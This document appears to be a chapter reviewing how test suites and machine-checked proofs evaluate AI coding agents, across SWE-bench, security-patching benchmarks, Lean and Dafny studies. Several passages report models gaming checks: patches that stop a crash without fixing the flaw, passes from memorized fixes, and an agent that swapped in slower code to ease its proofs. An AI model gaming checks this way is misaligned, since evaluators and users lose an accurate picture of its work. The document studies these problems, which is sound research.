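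OpenAI also found contamination, meaning that models had seen benchmark tasks or their solutions during training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the tests require an `edit_only` parameter that the task description does not mention. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1. When a test requires a detail that nobody could work out from the description, a model that has memorized the original fix has an advantage over one that programs equally well but has not memorized it. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

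That recommendation lasted about five months. The pass rate of frontier models on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI audited this benchmark too. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Two reviews of those 286 tasks then ran in parallel:

| | Agent-assisted review | Engineers' review |
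|---|---|---|
| Who judged | AI agents investigated each task several times, then a researcher decided | Five trained engineers per task, with further review of disagreements |
| What they worked from | The repository, which the agents could explore and run, and the models' attempts | The description, tests and reference solution, then the filter's analysis as support |
| Tasks judged broken | 200 (27.4% of 731) | 249 (34.1% of 731) |
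| Tasks with low coverage as the most common label | 4.1% of 731 | 9.4% of 731 |

The engineers were stricter and more often gave a task several labels. Their labels overlapped with the categories from the agent-assisted review in 74% of cases. One possible reason for the difference is that the agents could study nearby code, which often settles questions the description leaves open. The reviews were not fully independent, because the engineers could consult the filter's analysis after forming a first opinion. Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks the filter let through, so any faults there are missing from both counts.

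OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdrew its recommendation. Agents can still pass broken tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved only the sound ones would score 70%, so a score of 80.3% must include passes on at least a third of the broken tasks. Lenient tests could explain some of these passes, and the models may have guessed or remembered the missing details in others.

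### What strict tests cost an agent

Reviewing tasks by hand takes a lot of work, so Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, studied whether language models could find overly strict tests by reading only the task description and the tests. Two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, each rated tasks from 1 to 4 on whether the tests would reject a reasonable correct fix. A task was flagged as overspecified if both models rated it 3 or higher. On held-out tasks with known answers, this method flagged 89% of 112 overspecified tasks and 4% of 94 sound ones.

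Across the full benchmarks they flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the public SWE-Bench Pro tasks. If the error rates on the known tasks held for all of Verified, the true share *p* would satisfy

0.89*p* + 0.04(1 − *p*) = 0.23,

which gives a *p* of about 22%. The known tasks were clear cases, however, and nobody measured the models' accuracy on borderline ones. The estimate for Verified fits OpenAI's minimum of 16.4%. The estimate for Pro is higher than OpenAI's even though it covers only one kind of defect, perhaps because the two models read every task and counted a test as too strict if it rejected any reasonable fix, however unusual.

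A strict test does harm only if agents write the solutions it rejects. To check whether they do, Aggarwal and Hu collected 2,186 patches for flagged tasks from the 30 best submissions to Verified. Each patch had failed only the fail-to-pass tests. A model then loosened the tests where they required something the task description left open. The loosened tests still had to fail on the old code, pass on the reference fix and accept the patches that had passed before. 61% of the failed patches passed the loosened tests.

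One flagged task is to stop a Django date field from crashing when someone submits an enormous year. The test passes only if the field returns exactly "0-0-0". A fix that returns the submitted values, as the field already does for other invalid dates, stops the crash but fails the test.

Loosening any test lets more patches through, including wrong ones. As a control, Aggarwal and Hu forced the model to loosen tests on 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of 417 failed patches then passed. The rate on flagged tasks was 32 percentage points higher, which supports the flags, though the 95% confidence interval for the difference is wide, from 14 to 50. If every patch on the flagged tasks that passed only after loosening counted as a success, each of the top 30 submissions would gain between 33 and 60 of the 500 tasks. That is an upper limit, because a patch can pass the loosened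 tests and still be wrong in the part they no longer check.

*What the Specification Did Not Say* (Ding, 2026) looked at tests that depend on names, file paths and literal values that the description omits, a narrower problem that a program can trace. It mainly studied *SWE-Milestone* (2026), a benchmark in which agents develop a project through a series of connected stages called milestones. The benchmark's builders had AI agents write the descriptions by working backward from the finished code, because the original issues were often too vague or out of date.

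Of 98 graded milestones, 25 had a test that needed a name or path that the description did not state and an agent could not infer. Ding found that build units (parts of a project that compile together) that depended on such a name or path failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for comparable units that did not. The affected units might still have been harder in other ways, but a second experiment gives more direct evidence. Removing a single hidden name from the reference solution stopped the unit's tests from compiling in 126 of 128 cases. When a test file does not compile, none of its tests can run, including those unrelated to the missing name.

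The affected tests barely changed the leaderboard's order, although they shifted scores within individual projects and favoured agents that reproduced the original names. A fault that hurts every agent about equally lowers their scores without reordering them, so it matters less to a company choosing between two agents than to someone who reads the score as the share of programming work an agent can do. Aggarwal and Hu found that rankings were less stable on Verified, where counting the rescued patches would change the rank of 28 of the top 30 submissions. They added credit for these patches, whereas Ding removed tests. The gains differ between submissions by up to 27 tasks, enough to reorder those with similar scores.

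How people build a benchmark seems to greatly affect how often this problem occurs. In four other benchmarks, Ding found the problem in a third or more of the tasks when the descriptions were release notes or language model summaries, but in almost none when the builders had screened the tasks or written them to match their tests.

One repair is to add the missing names to the task description, but *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) points out that such hints may reveal design decisions the agent was supposed to make. It studies hints limited to the names that the tests and the code share. The other repair is to change the tests. In *CodeMidas* (2026), an agent reviews every condition in a test and removes any that the task description does not support. For example, a test may require a certain type of error without specifying the exact wording of its message. If a condition depends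 on a private part of the original code and no check of behaviour can replace it, the builders reject the task.

### Adding tests to catch wrong patches

Lenient tests need the opposite treatment. Write *A*(*T*) for the set of submissions that pass every test in a suite *T*. Adding a test *t* can only shrink this set or leave it unchanged:

*A*(*T* ∪ {*t*}) ⊆ *A*(*T*).

Adding a test can remove false acceptances but never false rejections, and a test that is too strict creates new false rejections. Loosening a test has the reverse effect. An evaluator who measures only one kind of error can make a benchmark worse while appearing to improve it.

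*UTBoost* (2025) used a language model to write extra test cases and identified 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified whose tests were insufficient. It also found errors in how the original harness read test results, which can produce a wrong verdict even when the test is good. A later system, SWE-ABS, adds tests for code that the existing tests never run. It then generates plausible but wrong patches and writes tests that reject them. According to Aggarwal and Hu, its test suites reject about 20% of the previously passing patches from the top 30 Verified submissions, and all 30 change rank.

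*Incident-Arena* (2026) cites a finding by Wang and colleagues that 7.8% of SWE-bench patches count as correct but fail the developers' own test suite. The harness evidently left out existing tests that would have caught these patches.

Evaluators usually check a new test by running it on the reference solution and discarding it if it fails. This step is essential, because *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) found that 61.9% of model-written repair tests failed on the reference solution. But the check shows only that a test accepts one correct solution, so it would not filter out the Pylint test that imports `get_annotation`.

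The same doubt applies to *TestJack* (2026), a system that audits runs that have already passed. According to Rajan, it writes tests for requirements that a patch may have violated and keeps those that the reference solution passes. These tests refuted 34.4% of 4,487 passing runs on five benchmarks, but some of the refutations could be new false rejections. To reduce that risk, the designers hide the solution from the agent that writes the tests and instruct it to base every test on the task description, the existing tests and the project's visible behaviour and conventions.

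Some evidence suggests that writing tests from the description helps. In one part of *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026), models reimplemented eight functions from Python's standard library, producing 15 buggy versions and 17 correct ones. Tests written from the specification caught every bug and rejected no correct code. Tests from a model told to look for edge cases caught 83% of the bugs but rejected correct code 68% of the time. The sample is small, and a real issue report is rarely as complete as a specification.

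Other projects have tried to repair SWE-Bench Pro. SWE-Bench Pro Verified collected 119 tasks with publicly reported problems and revised 102 of them. Aggarwal and Hu note that 75 of these were revised because their tests were too narrow. SWE-bench Pro V2, a larger effort, repaired or retired 480 of the 731 tasks, which took 404 hours of engineers' time. Rajan then tried to get wrong patches past the tests in a sample of 100 tasks from the repaired version and succeeded on 23.

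### Stopping a crash without fixing the flaw

Security benchmarks often use an especially narrow test. A vulnerability report may include a proof of concept, an input that crashes the program, and the benchmark checks whether that input still crashes it after the agent's patch. An agent can pass this check by blocking only one route to the crash or by disabling the affected feature.

Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, assembled 112 past bugs from 84 projects written in C or C++, Go and Rust. They graded each patch in four steps. The project had to build, the proof of concept had to cause no crash in ten attempts, the existing tests had to pass, and so did the tests that the developers had added with their own fix. Three Claude models gave these results:

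| Model | Crash stopped | Existing tests passed | Developers' new tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

About a third of the Opus 4.7 patches that stopped the crash failed the developers' new tests. The existing tests hardly distinguished between the models, which makes sense because they had also missed the original bug.

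A bug in PHP shows how tests can accept a faulty patch. The function `range` produces a list of numbers between two endpoints. It crashed on the call `range(9.9, [])` because it mistook the mixed inputs for text. The developers corrected the check that decides which inputs are text. A more defensive patch reports an error whenever either endpoint is not text. Both patches stop the crash and pass the existing tests, but the defensive one also rejects `range(9.9, '0')`, a call that PHP is meant to support. Only the developers' new test catches this mistake.

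These new tests come from the same kind of source as SWE-bench's, so they probably have some of the same faults. Le and colleagues confirmed that the developers' own patch passes them, but other correct patches might still fail. The PHP test is fair because it checks behaviour that the language was already meant to support. Other tests may require a particular error message. The share of sound patches from Opus 4.7 therefore probably lies between 60.7% and 90.2%.

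Crash test results are also easier to influence. When Le and colleagues told Sonnet 4.0 how to build and test each project, the number of C and C++ bugs for which it stopped the crash rose from 18 of 25 (72%) to 23 (92%). The number for which it passed the developers' new tests rose only from 7 (28%) to 9 (36%).

Newer agents score close to the maximum on this kind of benchmark. *PatchBench* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.6 Sol, limited to $5 per task, passed 97.3% of the 300 tasks in SEC-bench, which relies on a single proof of concept per task. The agent may have solved the tasks through real skill, recalled published fixes or merely suppressed the crashes, and the benchmark's checks cannot tell which.

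### Wrong verdicts from the surrounding system

A good test can still give a wrong verdict if the harness doesn't run it properly. In a task from the web framework Fiber, an agent fixed a vulnerability correctly and extended the project's tests to cover it. The harness then couldn't apply the developers' tests to the same file because the text no longer matched, so it recorded a failure. Le and colleagues found such conflicts in up to 32% of cases in a single run. Their remedy is to restore the affected test files before adding the new tests, and to report a failed installation separately from a failed test.

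They also traced long delays in Claude Code to a second model that it consulted before each command. Their system had no connection to that model, so every command waited about two minutes before it ran. A long task could therefore run out of time and look like the agent had failed. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*, reports that each of the five agent benchmarks the team reviewed left at least one of nine such pitfalls unaddressed. Some pitfalls raise scores, such as when the harness leaves the original fix in the project's history, where the agent can find it.

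Speed tests can also give the wrong verdict because their results depend on the machine. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) replayed the reference solutions of three benchmarks three times on each of four cloud machines. It counted a task as stable if the reference solution met the benchmark's own validity condition in every replay. By this measure, 411 of 498 tasks were stable in SWE-fficiency, 39 of 102 in GSO and 11 of 140 in SWE-Perf. On the other tasks, an agent could submit the reference solution and still fail on some machines.

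### What tests do well

Most of these faults come from reusing tests for a purpose their writers did not intend. Benchmark builders can avoid many of them by writing the tests and the task description together. *GameEngineBench* (2026), in which agents add features to networked games, links 1,032 of its 1,114 hidden tests to the stated requirements they check. Its builders revised the tests and instructions after a trial round, then made no further changes and graded only new attempts. When two experts independently reviewed 195 of the graded submissions, only three disagreements arose, all from ambiguous descriptions or uncertainty about how to interpret the behaviour.

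Tests are also good at detecting damage to existing features, which a reader of the patch can easily miss in a large project. On the SWE-bench Verified tasks that neither of Aggarwal and Hu's model judges flagged, about half of the 812 failing patches failed at least one pass-to-pass test. These tests rarely depend on how the agent solved the new problem, since they check behaviour that existed before the patch.

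If a test follows from the stated requirements, one failure shows that the code is wrong for that input, but a pass shows much less. Running code can also settle disputes about the tests themselves. Rajan had a model judge decide whether the reference solution would pass new tests and a known wrong patch would fail them. Execution could check 61 of the judge's favourable verdicts, and 30 of those were wrong.

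## What can a machine-checked proof establish that tests cannot?

A program can pass a thousand fair tests and still be wrong on an input that none of them tried. How much those passes are worth depends on how rare the bug is. Amrollahi and colleagues start with the simplest case, in which the tester draws inputs at random. Suppose a bug affects a share *e* of the inputs, weighted by how often the tester would draw each one. One test misses the bug with probability 1 − *e*, so *k* independent tests all miss it with probability

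(1 − *e*)ᵏ.

The faulty `unique_sorted` function described earlier fails only when a number occurs three or more times in the list. If one customer list in 10,000 contains such a number, then *e* = 0.0001, and 1,000 random tests will all miss the bug with probability 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. The tester would need roughly 30,000 lists to bring that probability below 5%. If 1,000 random tests all pass, the tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, only bugs that affect more than about 0.3% of inputs.

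Developers rarely choose their tests at random. Amrollahi and colleagues accept that well-chosen tests are much better than random ones at finding the kinds of bug developers have in mind, but such tests offer little protection against the kinds nobody thought of. For example, the binary search in Java's standard library found the midpoint of a range by adding two positions and halving the result. In a very large array, the sum could exceed the largest number the variable could hold. The bug went unnoticed for nearly a decade because no test used a large enough array.

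### Why a proof has no sampling error

A proof shows that code meets its specification for an arbitrary input, and therefore for every input, instead of checking particular ones. To prove the repaired `unique_sorted` correct, the agent shows that the loop invariant holds before the first pass, that each pass preserves it, and that it implies the specification once the loop ends. The length of this argument doesn't depend on how many lists exist. Testing every value of a single 64-bit integer would take about 585 years at a billion values per second.

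Logicians call a procedure sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. A proof checker is sound with respect to the specification, but it isn't complete. A fair test suite accepts all correct code along with some that is wrong, so it is complete but not sound. An evaluator therefore learns most from a proof that succeeds or a test that fails.

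The incompleteness stems from Rice's theorem (1953), by which no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. Amrollahi and colleagues present this as a limit on tests, but it applies to any fully automatic grader. A proof checker avoids it because it only confirms that each step of a supplied derivation follows the rules. The agent has to find the derivation, and it may fail for reasons that are not evidence of a bug, such as running out of time, missing the right invariant or needing a mathematical fact that nobody has yet added to the library.

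### Five verdicts instead of two

Amrollahi and colleagues built a grader that can also return no verdict. They used two Lean benchmarks, Verina with 189 tasks and VeriBench with 153, in which each task is a single function. VeriBench includes ports of older programming exercises, functions from Python's standard library, classical algorithms and a few security problems. The model received the precondition and postcondition and wrote its own implementation, without seeing the benchmark's reference solution. Each program then went through up to four stages:

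1. Lean checks that the code is well formed. If it still isn't after three retries, the verdict is "pipeline failure".
2. Lean runs the task's unit tests. If one fails, the verdict is "caught by tests".
3. The model makes up to 50 attempts to prove that the code meets its specification, with Lean's error messages as feedback. If one succeeds, the verdict is "proved correct".
4. The model makes up to 50 attempts to prove the opposite, that some input *x* satisfies the precondition *P*(*x*) but violates the postcondition *Q*(*x*, *f*(*x*)). If one succeeds, the verdict is "proved wrong". Otherwise the program stays undecided.

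The same model wrote the code and attempted both proofs. The results for two models were:

| Verdict | Opus 4.6, Verina | Opus 4.6, VeriBench | GPT-5.1, Verina | GPT-5.1, VeriBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline failure | 19.6% | 20.9% | 23.8% | 37.3% |
| Caught by tests | 5.3% | 39.9% | 4.2% | 34.0% |
| Proved correct | 15.3% | 0.7% | 18.5% | 0.7% |
| Proved wrong | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Undecided | 59.8% | 38.6% | 53.4% | 28.1% |

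Opus 4.6 would have scored 75.1% on Verina with tests alone, but it proved only 29 of those 142 passing programs correct, about one in five. On VeriBench it proved one of 60. The VeriBench tests also rejected far more programs, which suggests that its programs are harder to write as well as to prove correct.

The row of zeros could mean that every program that passed the tests was correct, or that some were faulty and the model failed to prove it. To prove a program faulty, the model would have had to guess a bad input, then prove that the input was permitted and that the output broke the specification. Amrollahi and colleagues consider this harder than proving a program correct, because Lean had no automated proof step to search for such inputs. They think the first explanation is more likely, since the tasks are simple and the models strong. Running each undecided program on many random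 inputs and checking the outputs against the postcondition, wherever a computer can evaluate it, would have provided more evidence with little effort, but the pipeline has no such stage.

The 59.8% is the share of programs for which the model could supply neither kind of proof. It does not estimate how often tests accept wrong code, because the researchers inspected some of the undecided programs, found all of them correct, and concede that most of the rest probably are too. The share also depends heavily on the set-up. Each reply was limited to 4,096 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words), and the model had to write proofs about the code it had already written, even if a different version would have been easier to verify.

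### A SWE-bench bug stated in Lean

Unlike Verina and VeriBench, SWE-bench has no formal specifications. To find out whether proofs could be useful there, Amrollahi and colleagues formalised six bugs that had already been fixed, two each from SymPy, scikit-learn and the astronomy library astropy.

One of the SymPy bugs concerns derangements, which are rearrangements of a list that leave no element in its original place. SymPy's `generate_derangements` was supposed to discard every rearrangement that left an element in place, but it compared each candidate with a sorted copy of the list instead of the list itself. The function worked when the list was already sorted. Given the list [1, 0], however, the old code compared the candidate [1, 0] with [0, 1], found a difference at both positions and accepted the candidate, although nothing had moved.

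The formal specification is a single statement about the filter that accepts or rejects candidates. For all lists *s* and *p*,

if filter(*s*, *p*) = true, then *pᵢ* ≠ *sᵢ* at every position *i*.

Lean accepted a proof that the fixed filter satisfies this statement and a proof that the old filter violates it, with [1, 0] as the counterexample. The statement covers only this error, so a filter that rejected every candidate would also satisfy it.

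The six specifications are encouragingly short, with a median length of 28 lines, but the comparison with tests is less favourable to proofs than it first appears. The project test suites that accepted the buggy code were from before the fix, and the tests that SWE-bench uses would have rejected it. The researchers also knew what each bug was when they wrote its specification, and they picked the six clearest examples from about 20 attempts. The proofs apply to small Lean models of the functions, not to the Python code itself.

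The formal statement covers lists that the new test doesn't. If a later version of the filter fails only on lists of seven elements, the test for [1, 0] will still pass, but no one will be able to prove the statement.

### What agents could prove by late 2026

Amrollahi and colleagues predicted that the provers of the time would leave more programs undecided in larger projects, and that stronger provers would leave fewer. Provers have since improved very quickly.

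Results on the vericoding benchmark show how quickly models are getting better at writing verified code. "Vericoding" means giving a model a formal specification and asking for both code and a proof. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) reported success rates of 27% in Lean, 44% in Verus and 82% in Dafny, with five attempts on most tasks. Models have to write more of the proof themselves in Lean than in Verus or Dafny. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) reported that by May 2026, an agent using GPT-5.4 solved 95.0% of 423 of the benchmark's Lean specifications. The agent could call the model up to 50 times per task and search Mathlib, Lean's main library of formal mathematics.

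The 27% and the 95.0% come from different sets of tasks, so the gap between them overstates the progress somewhat. Verina allows a rough comparison because Bursuc and colleagues included it in their benchmark. The 423 specifications match the combined size of three of the benchmark's Lean sources, including Verina, which has 189 tasks. If Yao used those three, GPT-5.4 solved at least 168 Verina tasks (89%), even if all its failures were on Verina. GPT-5.1 had proved 35 under Amrollahi and colleagues' conditions. Part of the improvement probably comes from the method, since a vericoding agent may rewrite its code to make the proof easier.

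Single functions are a poor guide to larger software, where changing one file can break proofs in several others. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) builds a benchmark from 43 whole repositories, 30 originally in Python and 13 in languages designed for verification, and translates them into Lean with 2,705 specifications in total. The code covers areas such as smart contracts, distributed systems and data structures. Earlier benchmarks tested only part of this work. CLEVER poses one function at a time, although it also requires the model's own specification to match a reference. VeriSoftBench takes 500 proof tasks from real Lean projects but gives the agent the finished code.

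One of Vero's specifications concerns a small banking program. For every account number and every ledger, if the account does not yet exist, then creating it must give it a balance of zero. The agent has to write the function that creates accounts, the function that reads balances, and a proof that the two work together in this way. In a second mode, the agent receives working code and writes only the proofs. An agent solves a repository only if it proves every specification within 90 minutes:

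| Agent program and model | Solved, code and proofs | Solved, proofs only |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort | 27 of 43 | 25 of 43 |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 at extra-high effort | 8 of 43 | 10 of 43 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 at default effort | 2 of 43 | 6 of 43 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 5 at extra-high effort | 2 of 43 | 2 of 43 |

A missing proof establishes little, as the two GPT-5.5 rows illustrate. The model solved 2 repositories at its default effort and 27 when it could reason for longer. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 ran out of time while they were still writing proofs, and they had written nothing for about 78% of the specifications they left unproved.

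GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort proved 87.3% of the individual specifications, but it proved every specification in only 63% of the repositories. Ye and colleagues prefer the repository figure because an agent can raise the specification figure by proving easy specifications, and because the code may violate a specification that remains unproved. Their preference is reasonable for certifying software. The specification figure is also useful for measuring an agent's progress, since the repository figure counts a repository with one missing proof as a failure, just like a repository with no proofs.

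The hard specifications tend to depend on a chain of lemmas, smaller results used in a longer proof. Ye and colleagues measured how long a chain each specification needed in one successful set of proofs. In the other runs where agents wrote both code and proofs, the agents proved 83.9% of the specifications that needed no such lemmas and 50.6% of those that needed a chain of four or more. Nearly all the complete solutions reused lemmas across several specifications, as programmers reuse functions.

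Agents sometimes made the proofs easier by choosing a simpler algorithm. In five cases the researchers examined, the agent replaced a hard-to-verify method with a slower one that met the same specifications. It then proved all 250 specifications, compared with 201 when it had to work with the original code. The new code was correct, but a user who needed speed would have been worse off. An evaluator who grades by proof should therefore measure performance separately.

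Vero also lets agents prove that a task is faulty. An agent can submit a proof that no program could satisfy a specification, that several specifications contradict one another, or, in the mode where it receives the code, that the supplied code is wrong. While Ye and colleagues were building the benchmark, this feature helped them find several errors that human reviewers had missed. An agent given an impossible task can thus prove that the fault isn't its own, which would have helped many of the agents that failed SWE-bench's overly strict tests.

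These figures date from August 2026, and stronger models have appeared since, so agents can probably now complete more than the 27 repositories. The benchmark also favours code that translates neatly into Lean. It has no concurrent protocols, in which the order of simultaneous events matters.

### Proofs about software in use

Agents have also begun to prove properties of software already in use. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in collaboration with the verification company Theorem. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, the researchers automatically converted existing fuzz tests, which run a library on huge numbers of generated inputs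 to look for crashes, into formal specifications. Claude then had to prove that no input up to 64 megabytes would cause a failure.

Fuzzing and proof were both used to look for the same kind of fault in the same libraries, so the results are close to a direct comparison between sampling and proof. While working on the proofs, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that the fuzzing had missed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) specifies that the no-crash guarantee is limited to 239 points of entry into the libraries and assumes a mathematical model of the processor and operating system. The guarantee also does not rule out wrong answers, which a library can return without crashing.

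Google DeepMind used a system called AlphaProof Code to prove more than the absence of crashes. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) describes how the system's agents wrote millions of lines of Lean proof to verify the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal down to machine instructions. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the proof covers a purpose-built program that handles one-to-one sessions and messages, but not the rest of Signal's library.

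*AlphaProof Code* (Schock, 2026) reports that, in the Signal project, DeepMind also put two previously fixed bugs back into a separate copy of the code, and that the system proved both altered versions insecure. That verdict never occurred in Amrollahi and colleagues' experiment. So agents can now prove real code incorrect as well as correct, at least when they have a precise security property. However, the companies selected their targets, so neither project gives a success rate for ordinary programming requests.

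### Which coding tasks have something to prove

Although optimistic about the technology, Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, urges people to stop describing software as "formally verified" without saying which properties they verified. He compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat. An engineer can say exactly what an engine must do, but a good seat depends on taste and on who sits in it. The same is true of coding tasks, and many of them have an engine part and a seat part:

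| Task | A property that an agent could prove | What the proof would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Fix a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic | It returns exactly the numbers that solve the equation | Speed and readability |
| Reorganise old code | The new version gives the same output as the old one on every input | Whether the new version is easier to maintain |
| Write and read a file format | Reading a saved value always gives back the original | Whether the error messages are helpful |
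| Make a library safer | No permitted input causes a crash | Whether the results are right |
| Write documentation | Very little | Accuracy, clarity and choice of examples |
| Design an interface | Some details, such as that a locked account cannot log in | Whether people find it easy to use |

The easiest properties to state are those that apply to almost any program, such as the absence of crashes. Published standards are also a good source of properties to prove. OpenNET reports that Claude proved the Linux kernel's implementation of the zlib compression format follows the format's official specification. When a programmer reorganises code without changing what it does, the old version can serve as the specification, although code proved equivalent to it would have the same bugs.

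Logic bugs are harder, because the program runs normally but does the wrong thing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines them as conflicts between a program's behaviour and the implicit rules for how it should work. Such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools look for. An agent can't prove that a program follows an implicit rule until someone has made the rule explicit. For example, an online shop may need to ensure that nobody uses the same discount twice. This rule is simple to formalise once someone thinks of it, but it may be missing from both the code and its tests.

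Amrollahi and colleagues are hopeful about SWE-bench because 1,083 of its 2,294 tasks involve mathematical Python libraries, the area where Lean's library is strongest. That count probably overstates how many tasks suit a proof. The modular arithmetic task in SymPy is a good candidate, and a full specification would have shown agents that they had to fix all three faults the tests checked. But scikit-learn is also a mathematical library, and the dispute over its `copy` argument was about whether to repair or retire it, which no theorem can settle. A formal specification that required the developers' exact warning would reject a sensible repair just as unfairly as their test did.

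The everyday work in Explyt's benchmark includes even less that could be proved. In the Klaw scenario, the user asked for unit tests, fixed headings and pauses for approval. A simple program can check the headings, but a reader has to judge whether the tests are good. A proof would be useful for the permissions code, which the agent wasn't asked to change.

Amrollahi and colleagues want benchmarks to keep tests and add some tasks that require proofs, with specifications that experts review once and that can be reused for every later model. They acknowledge that multi-file, stateful and concurrent code need better tools first. Vero has since made progress on multi-file code.

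The difficulty of writing a specification matters more as proofs become easier to produce. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to deciding what to prove and how to model the program. Their employer, Runtime Verification, sells this kind of expertise, but the results above are consistent with their argument. Tolmach and Klaus also see value in formalising code before anyone completes a proof, because it forces people and models to spell out their assumptions. They cite Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic and asked Opus 5.5 to formalise the company's software kit for building agents. A couple of short prompts led to 16 pull requests that fixed bugs and race conditions. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real but caution that a run like this doesn't establish that the remaining code is correct.

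## How can proved code still be wrong?

A proof checker has no access to the user's request, so it cannot check whether the specification matches that request. Vempaty and colleagues found this problem in their own pipeline, VCG. In VCG, language models write a Dafny specification, an implementation and a proof, and Dafny then translates the verified program into Python or Rust. When they audited VCG before launch, about 27% of the components that Dafny had accepted contained no guarantee that mentioned the specification written for them. They caution that this figure still needs checking against the original records.

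"Verified" can refer to three separate claims about a program. The first is that the verifier accepted it, the second is that the guarantee it proved refers to the external specification, which is written separately for the task, and the third is that this specification captures what the user wanted.

### Finding the largest number in a list

One example is a Dafny method that should return the largest number in a list. A Dafny method states its guarantees in `ensures` clauses. The specification is in a separate file and defines a predicate called `MaxCorrect`, which is a named condition that is either true or false. For a non-empty list, a full definition requires that the result is in the list and that no number in the list is larger.

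If the method has no `ensures` clause, nothing connects it to `MaxCorrect`, even if `MaxCorrect` is flawless. Dafny still checks basic properties, such as whether the method terminates, but it will accept the method whatever number the method returns.

Now suppose the method does guarantee `MaxCorrect`, but the predicate requires only that the result is not negative. This specification is vacuous because a method that always returns 0 satisfies it. Dafny accepts that method even though it returns 0 for the list [5, 3, 7].

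| What the method guarantees | Would Dafny accept a method that always returns 0? | Does it refer to `MaxCorrect`? | Does it capture the request? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | No | No |
| `MaxCorrect`, meaning "the result is not negative" | Yes | Yes | No |
| Both full conditions, written directly in the method | No | No | Yes |
| `MaxCorrect`, meaning both full conditions | No | Yes | Yes |

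A method that states both conditions directly is as well specified as one that refers to `MaxCorrect`. The lack of a reference to it is therefore a warning sign, but does not prove that the guarantee is empty.

### A rule for detecting missing guarantees

Vempaty and colleagues turned the question about references into a rule that a program can check. A method passes if it has at least one `ensures` clause and at least one of its clauses names a predicate or function that the specification defines. For a method with clauses *E*₁, …, *Eₙ* and a specification *S*, the rule is

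*n* ≥ 1, and for some *i* and some *p* in Preds(*S*), *p* is in Ids(*Eᵢ*).

Preds(*S*) is the set of predicates and functions that *S* defines, and Ids(*Eᵢ*) is the set of names that appear in clause *Eᵢ*. The check reads the program without running it and takes less than 10 milliseconds per component.

They applied the rule to a pipeline by Li and colleagues (2025) that uses Dafny as a stepping stone to Python. They reproduced it with Claude Opus 4.7 and made ten attempts at each problem in three collections of short programming exercises:

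| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that Dafny accepted | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any `ensures` clause | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Accepted programs that passed the binding rule | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

The drop from 99.1% to 1.9% is less alarming than it looks because the reproduced prompt never asked for postconditions. Its worked example has a method with no postconditions, followed by a list of `expect` statements that each give the answer for a particular input. Dafny checks these statements when the program runs but assumes them during verification. The model copied this pattern, and Vempaty and colleagues blame the use of the acceptance rate as a measure of quality, not the pipeline.

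On HumanEval, 94.7% of the accepted programs had no `ensures` clause, so Dafny cannot have proved any general statement about their answers. Another 3.4% had a clause that did not refer to the specification, though some of those clauses may be good.

Most of the programs were correct, but far fewer than the 99.1% that Dafny accepted. Of the 1,640 attempts, 92.6% passed HumanEval's standard tests, but only 1,270 (77%) passed a stricter suite called HumanEval+. Since Dafny had accepted 1,625, at least 355 accepted programs (22%) failed the stricter tests.

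### Specifications that are too weak

VCG now enforces the binding rule, so every component it labels verified refers to its specification, but some of the code is still wrong. On MBPP-Rust, a set of 208 small Rust problems, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5%) failed hidden tests. On the 687 LeetCode-style problems in VeriContest, a benchmark for verifiable Rust, 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) failed them.

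A weak specification is only one possible cause of these failures. The fault could also be in the translation from Dafny to Rust, the code that connects the program to the tests, or the tests themselves. Vempaty and colleagues did not sort the failures by cause. The percentages also cover only attempts that reached full verification. Of all attempts, 6.0% on MBPP-Rust and 3.3% on VeriContest produced verified programs that failed tests.

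VeriContest includes a more direct check called Post2Exe, which turns the postcondition into a small program and runs it on outputs known to be right or wrong. Given the list [5, 3, 7] and the wrong output 0, the weak version of `MaxCorrect` would return "true" and fail the check.

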